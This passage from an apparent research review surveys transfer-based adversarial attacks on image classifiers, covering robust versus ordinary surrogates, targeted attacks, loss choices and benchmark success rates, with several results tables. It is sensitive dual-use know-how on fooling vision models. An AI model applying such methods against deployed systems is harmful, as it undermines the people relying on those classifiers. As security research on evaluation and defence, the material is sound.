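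They trained 36 network designs robustly and obtained ordinary versions of the same designs. For the transfer test, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. The attack, called MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. The l-infinity budget was 16/255, and the test used 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the victims' average accuracy:

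| Surrogate | Victim | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| Robustly trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | Robustly trained | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| Robustly trained | Robustly trained | 64.3% | 13.2% |

The robustly trained surrogate did better than its ordinary counterpart in all 32 pairings with robustly trained victims and in 27 of 32 with ordinary victims. The five exceptions were mostly pairs of closely related designs. An ordinary DenseNet-121, for example, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5 percent, while the robust version reduced it to 12.0 percent.

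This agrees with Fenaux and colleagues for hardened victims, but the two sets of results conflict for ordinary ones. Against ordinary victims, the defended surrogates from RobustBench were less than a third as effective as ordinary surrogates, while those of Awad and colleagues were slightly more effective.

#### Smoothness against alignment

The strength of the robust training probably explains much of the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against perturbations no larger than 2/255. RobustBench ranks networks by their resistance to perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so its entries generally have to withstand larger perturbations.

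Zhang and colleagues had already found that transfer improves when the surrogate has had a little robust training and gets worse when it has had a lot. They explain this by the surrogate's smoothness, which they measure by the largest curvature of its loss in any direction, and the cosine between its gradient and the victim's. As the training budget grows from zero, curvature falls steeply at first, while the cosine declines gradually. Further robust training makes the surrogate little smoother, but the cosine keeps falling.

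They attribute the falling cosine to the altered training images, which differ from natural ones in ways that an ordinary victim was not trained on. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two photographs and their labels, lowered ResNet-18's average cosine with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.035. This supports the general idea that different training data produce different gradients, but it does not isolate the cause of the fall in robust training.

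Smoothness also helps more when the attacker's budget is larger, because the surrogate's gradient at the original image has to remain useful over a longer distance. The next table gives the success rates that Zhang and colleagues obtained with PGD, averaged over four ordinary victims on each data set. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogate | CIFAR-10, mildly robust surrogate | ImageNette, ordinary surrogate | ImageNette, mildly robust surrogate |
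|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 55% | 57% | 11% | 17% |
| 8/255 | 81% | 87% | 27% | 58% |
| 16/255 | 94% | 97% | 59% | 97% |

On ImageNette, mild robust training added 5 percentage points at the smallest budget and 38 at the largest. Awad and colleagues used mildly robust surrogates and the largest of these budgets, the combination most favourable to their claim. Fenaux and colleagues used more strongly defended surrogates and smaller attack budgets, where alignment matters more. Both results can therefore be correct, but the experiments also differ in their attacks and training methods, and no one has varied all these factors together.

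Across the many surrogates that Zhang and colleagues trained, smoothness and cosine together accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in attack success, depending on the victim and the budget. Jiang and Chen found a much weaker relationship for single images.

#### Matching the victim's training

An attacker can also obtain a smooth surrogate without robust training, by penalising the surrogate for large gradients. Zhang and colleagues combined such a penalty with a training method that favours weights whose neighbours also perform well. They then attacked two robustly trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, one with a training budget of 0.01 and the other with 0.05. All the surrogates were ResNet-18 networks, and the attacks were untargeted:

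| Surrogate | Victim with training budget 0.01 | Victim with training budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 22.5% |
| Smooth, without robust training | 89.2% | 47.1% |
| Trained in the same way as the victim | 77.0% | 69.6% |

The smooth surrogate worked best against the mildly hardened victim, even though it had not seen any adversarial images in training. This fits the cosines, which suggest that mild robust training barely changes the direction of the victim's gradient. Smoothness alone was evidently not enough against the more strongly hardened victim, where the surrogate trained like the victim did much better.

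All these attacks ran offline, so they don't show how much feedback from a strongly hardened victim would help. Small steps might still raise the victim's loss fairly often, since robust training reduces the curvature that can make a two-sided test fail in both directions. But robust training also shrinks the gradient, which makes such failures more likely and means each successful step raises the loss less. Even an attacker who passed most of the tests could therefore run out of budget.

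### Why low transfer does not prove robustness

A transfer attack may fail because the victim is robust or because the surrogate supplied a poor direction, so a defender who runs only transfer attacks might overestimate the victim's security. The eight robustly trained networks of Awad and colleagues kept an average accuracy of 48 percent against transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates with a budget of 16/255. When Awad and colleagues attacked the same networks with PGD, using the networks' own gradients, a budget of 5/255 was enough to reduce average accuracy to about 10 percent.

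Successful alterations therefore existed within less than a third of the offline attacker's budget, but attacks using ordinary surrogates mostly failed to find them. Attacks using robustly trained surrogates and the full 16/255 budget reduced accuracy to 13 percent. The victims were easy to fool, and the attacks with ordinary surrogates failed because the gradients pointed in the wrong direction.

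Uesato and colleagues made the general argument in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Security depends on the victim's accuracy on the worst permitted alteration of each image. No one can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers measure accuracy under a particular attack, which can only overestimate it. A defender who selects designs by this measure may end up with a network that hinders that attack without being more secure. Uesato and colleagues attacked several then-recent defences with optimisation methods that need no gradients, and reduced their accuracy to nearly zero.

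SPSA, one of those methods, also probes at random. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, it fooled the randomising victim on only 9.6 percent of images, while smooth probes with a surrogate fooled the same victim on 82.3 percent. An attack that reveals the weakness of one defence can make another look stronger than it is, especially when the attacker has too few queries to average out the noise.

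## Attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class

Surrogate gradients fail most often in targeted attacks, where the victim network has to output one particular wrong class. In 2016, images built on a single ImageNet network made another network output the chosen class at most 4 percent of the time. In a 2026 benchmark, the best attack from a single surrogate succeeded on 78 percent of images, averaged over seven ordinary victims. Better attack methods have removed most of the failures against ordinary networks, but almost none against a robustly trained one.

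### Why a chosen class is harder

On ImageNet, a targeted attack has to raise one chosen class above all 999 others, while an untargeted attack only has to raise any wrong class above the correct one. Suppose a victim model gives a photograph of a sled dog the scores 9 for "sled dog", 6 for "wolf", 2 for "cup" and 1 for "teapot". An untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 3, while an attacker who wants "teapot" has to close a gap of 8. If the perturbation raises "teapot" by 9 but also raises "cup" by 9, because the two objects look alike, the victim predicts "cup" and the attack fails, even though the surrogate's gradient raised the "teapot" score.

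The wider gap requires the surrogate's gradient to align more closely with the victim's. An untargeted attack that moves in a nearly straight line under the usual l2 budget needs a cosine of roughly 0.04 between the two gradients. If the victim responds equally strongly to targeted and untargeted steps, a gap 8/3 as wide requires a cosine of about 0.11. Cosines between ImageNet networks are 0.01 to 0.04, which is at best barely enough for the untargeted attack and well short of what the targeted one needs.

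Damage to the image also helps a targeted attack less than an untargeted one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gaussian noise made the networks misclassify some images, but never as the target class. For this reason, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use targeted attacks to control for the bias of untargeted tests.

A single gradient step usually fails to produce the chosen class, even on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues plotted the predictions of several networks in a plane around one photograph that included the gradient direction of VGG-16. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 classes in that plane, so a step along the gradient could not reach most target classes, whatever its length.

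### One surrogate or several

Liu and colleagues chose target classes far in meaning from the true ones. With many steps, they could make the surrogate assign every image to its target class, but they concluded that such images "almost never transfer with their target labels" to other networks. A larger perturbation did not help. Even when they counted an attack as successful if the target was among the victim's top five classes, the highest success rate was 10 percent.

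They then attacked several surrogates at once. Their joint loss is the negative logarithm of the target's average probability:

$$L = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(t \mid x)$$

where pᵢ(t | x) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target class t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They used equal weights, left out each of the five networks in turn, and attacked it with images built on the other four:

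| Victim | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The joint loss clearly helped, but attacks on the ResNets had an advantage because two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no surrogate from their own family and predicted the target class much less often. The perturbations were also very large, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 on a scale of 255, almost four times the l2 length that Lord and colleagues allow.

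A second plane suggests why using several surrogates helps. On it, Liu and colleagues drew the region around one image that each network assigns to the target class. The four surrogates' regions overlapped closely. ResNet-101, which was not used to make the attack, had a smaller region with almost the same centre. An image near the centre would therefore fall inside ResNet-101's region as well as a surrogate's, but an image just inside the edge of a surrogate's region could fall outside ResNet-101's.

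Katzir and Elovici's attack stops close to the surrogate's boundary, and its targeted results were correspondingly poor. On MNIST, the average altered image made only 2 percent of victims predict the target class, compared with 8 percent for untargeted success, and no original image averaged more than 60 percent.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. They subjectively judged the returned labels to be close to the target for 18 of 100 images built on four surrogates and 2 of 100 built on VGG-16 alone. Many of the images that missed the target were still misclassified. The service returned labels unrelated to the true class for 76 of the images built on four surrogates and 57 of those built on VGG-16.

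### When the attacker can query the victim

SWITCH, which tries the surrogate's gradient and then its opposite, also did worse with a chosen target. Ma and colleagues used the next class in the data set's numbering as the target. The table gives the range of success rates across victims under the l2 norm:

| Data set | Classes | Surrogate's gradient only | Opposite step allowed | Random probes only |
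|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15–56% | 71–91% | 98–100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10–15% | 74–78% | 96–100% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | about 4% | 68–75% | 72–88% |

Random probing again shows that the budget was large enough for most images, but on TinyImageNet its successful attacks took about three times as many queries as SWITCH's.

Targeted success seems to depend heavily on the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests use the same image size, budget and network designs. Without the opposite step, average targeted success falls from 42 percent on CIFAR-10 to 12 percent on CIFAR-100, while average untargeted success rises slightly, from 70 to 75 percent. This fits a hypothesis in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, that attacks transfer less well the more specific their target is. A five-word target sentence there is one of about 10²⁶ possibilities.

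#### Failed steps

In targeted attacks on the two CIFAR data sets, the surrogate gradient step failed to raise the loss in 73 to 84 percent of iterations. SWITCH then tried the opposite step, which raised the loss in 47 to 67 percent of those cases. Neither step raised the loss in 27 to 39 percent of all iterations, compared with 4 to 25 percent in untargeted attacks.

These figures make the surrogate look worse than a random direction. This may be partly due to how SWITCH moves. If a step opposite to the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss, the surrogate's next gradient may still point roughly back to the previous image. Trying it then adds another failure, and this can happen many times in a row. Hard images also make up much of the total. Under the l2 norm, 65 to 79 percent of all queries were spent on images on which SWITCH failed.

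The gradients deteriorated much less than the success rates. Ma and colleagues measured cosines between the gradients of eight surrogates and those of WRN-28 on CIFAR-10. With a target class, the average cosines ranged from 0.085 to 0.189, and each surrogate's average was 20 to 39 percent lower than in the untargeted attack. Attacks with surrogates still succeeded 80 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for random vectors. But successful attacks with surrogates needed only 1.7 to 3.6 times fewer queries than those with random vectors, compared with 5 to 16 times fewer without a target. The query comparison somewhat understates the surrogates' value because it leaves out the many images on which random vectors failed.

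#### Failed images

Lord and colleagues ran GFCS on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and four surrogates. It still did considerably better than its fallback alone, but it succeeded without the fallback, using only loss gradients, on just a large minority of the images. On most images, the attack therefore reached at least one point where all four gradients failed in both directions. In the untargeted attacks, the loss gradients of the same four surrogates had succeeded without the fallback on 80 to 99 percent of images.

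Lord and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted attack would usually fail without the fallback. So their statement that transfer typically succeeds does not hold for the loss gradient in targeted attacks, although the surrogates' other class-score gradients still gave useful directions. Like Ma and colleagues, they used the logarithm of the target's probability as the loss, which may have made the gradients look worse than necessary.

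### Too few steps and a saturating loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that earlier studies had made targeted transfer look harder than it is. Those studies typically stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones. They also mostly used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds on the surrogate.

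If z stands for the surrogate's scores and p for its probabilities, the loss for target class t and its derivative are

$$L_{CE} = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

If the target leads its only serious competitor by 5 points, its probability is 0.993 and the derivative is −0.007. At a lead of 10 points, the derivative is about −0.00005. The surrogate then gives the target class a probability of almost 1, but the victim may not, and the loss has almost no gradient left to strengthen the attack. Zhao and colleagues instead maximise the target's score directly with the loss −z_t, whose derivative is always −1.

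They tested both losses on 12 pairs of ImageNet networks with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Every attack used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. The table gives targeted success rates for some of the pairs, as Zhao and colleagues report them, and the average over all 12:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Target score, 20 steps | Target score, 300 steps |
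|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 13.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Average over 12 pairs | 6.1% | 9.9% | 8.3% | 22.7% |

More steps alone raised the average success rate by about 4 percentage points, and the new loss alone raised it by about 2. Together they raised it by nearly 17, because extra steps help little unless the loss keeps moving the image toward the chosen class. This supports Zhao and colleagues' argument, but the repaired attack still failed on 77 percent of images on average. Its success rate never exceeded 14 percent with VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNet-50 and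 DenseNet-121 make those networks better surrogates.

The older experiments confirm that more steps are not enough. Liu and colleagues ran their optimiser for 100 iterations, and Ma and colleagues allowed their uncorrected attack up to 10,000, yet on ImageNet and TinyImageNet both attacks had success rates of about 4 percent at best.

Those attacks also lacked random resizing, which Zhao and colleagues found essential. Resizing alone improved targeted transfer substantially, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Jiang and Chen obtained much smaller gains from resizing with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Adding it to their targeted momentum attack raised success from 0.2 to 0.7 percent against Swin-B and from 0.6 to 1.2 percent against Inception-v3. Replacing the surrogate with a robustly trained network helped more, raising success without resizing to 2.7 and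 5.2 percent. Adding resizing to the attack with the robust surrogate lowered both rates by about a third.

#### Length or direction

The shrinking derivative does not fully explain why cross-entropy does worse. Because these attacks normalise each gradient and use only the signs of the momentum, making a gradient 100 times shorter changes nothing by itself. Writing out the direction in which cross-entropy moves the image gives a better explanation:

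$$-\nabla_x L_{CE} = (1-p_t)\left(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_j\right)$$

Normalisation removes the factor in front, leaving the gradient of the target's score minus a weighted average of the gradients of all other scores. Most of the weight falls on the surrogate's strongest remaining competitors, so part of each step suppresses classes that may not be the victim's strongest competitors. Rounding adds to the problem because, in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 17 points makes the target's probability exactly 1, and the target's own gradient then disappears from the sum.

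Results for two other losses in the same paper support this explanation. One, Po+Trip, makes the gradient grow during the attack, but averaged only 10.8 percent after 300 steps, barely more than cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to steps that become too long, although a sign step has the same length whatever the gradient. The other is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which subtracts the strongest competing score from the target's. Its gradient does not fade either, yet with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it did 20 percent worse on average than the target's score alone. Zhao and colleagues suspect that suppressing other classes hinders the attack.

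*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports similar cross-entropy results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with success rates of 44.9 percent against DenseNet-121, 30.5 percent against VGG-16 and 3.9 percent against Inception-v3. Fine-tuning the finished perturbation in the surrogate's feature space and averaging the intermediate results raised these rates to 66.3, 60.2 and 13.6 percent. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the rate against VGG-16 rose from 11.3 to 50.3 percent. The surrogates evidently contained much more information about the target class than the cross-entropy attack had used.

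### The best recent results

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark has the highest recent rates. Its targeted attacks run for 300 iterations with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The table compares three of them, all with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. "Target score" is the attack of Zhao and colleagues. Everywhere cuts the image into small regions and feeds them to the surrogate together, so that the perturbation covers more of the places a network might rely on. L2T also transforms the image before computing each gradient.

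| Victim | Target score | Everywhere | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22.8% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 16.7% | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 19.4% | 44.5% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 2.4% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PiT | 5.5% | 46.0% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | 24.7% | 72.6% | 93.6% |
| Swin | 10.5% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| Robustly trained network | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

L2T's targeted attacks succeeded 78 percent of the time on average against the seven ordinary victims, so about a fifth still failed. They failed most often against the plain vision transformer, ViT, on more than half of the images. L2T's overall success is striking because it was designed for untargeted attacks and used only one surrogate.

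Using several surrogates with a simple joint loss did not produce similar results. When Wang and colleagues ran the averaging method of Liu and colleagues, each of the four transformers assigned the target class to at most 0.9 percent of images. How the attacker transforms the image can evidently matter more than the number of surrogates.

The exact rates call for some caution. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best attack of its kind, but L2T does better against every ordinary victim in their table. The target-score attack also succeeded on only 22.8 percent of images against VGG-16, compared with 62.7 percent in the original paper. On ResNet-50 itself, it reached the target class on only 57.2 percent of images, while Zhao and colleagues report perfect success. Different surrogate weights could explain these lower rates, since Wang and colleagues recommend a newer version of ResNet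 trained with stronger data augmentation.

A guided denoiser gave almost no protection against L2T, which succeeded on 86.8 percent of images, but cleaning the images with a diffusion model reduced L2T's success rate to 2.9 percent. Against the robustly trained network, every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3 percent of images. The 45.2 percent listed for OPS is probably an error, because it falls within the range of the benchmark's untargeted results for the same network.

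Longer attacks and better losses have thus not measurably improved targeted transfer from an ordinary surrogate to this hardened victim. A robustly trained surrogate might do better, as it does in untargeted attacks, but in their targeted test Jiang and Chen tried their robust surrogate only on ordinary victims.
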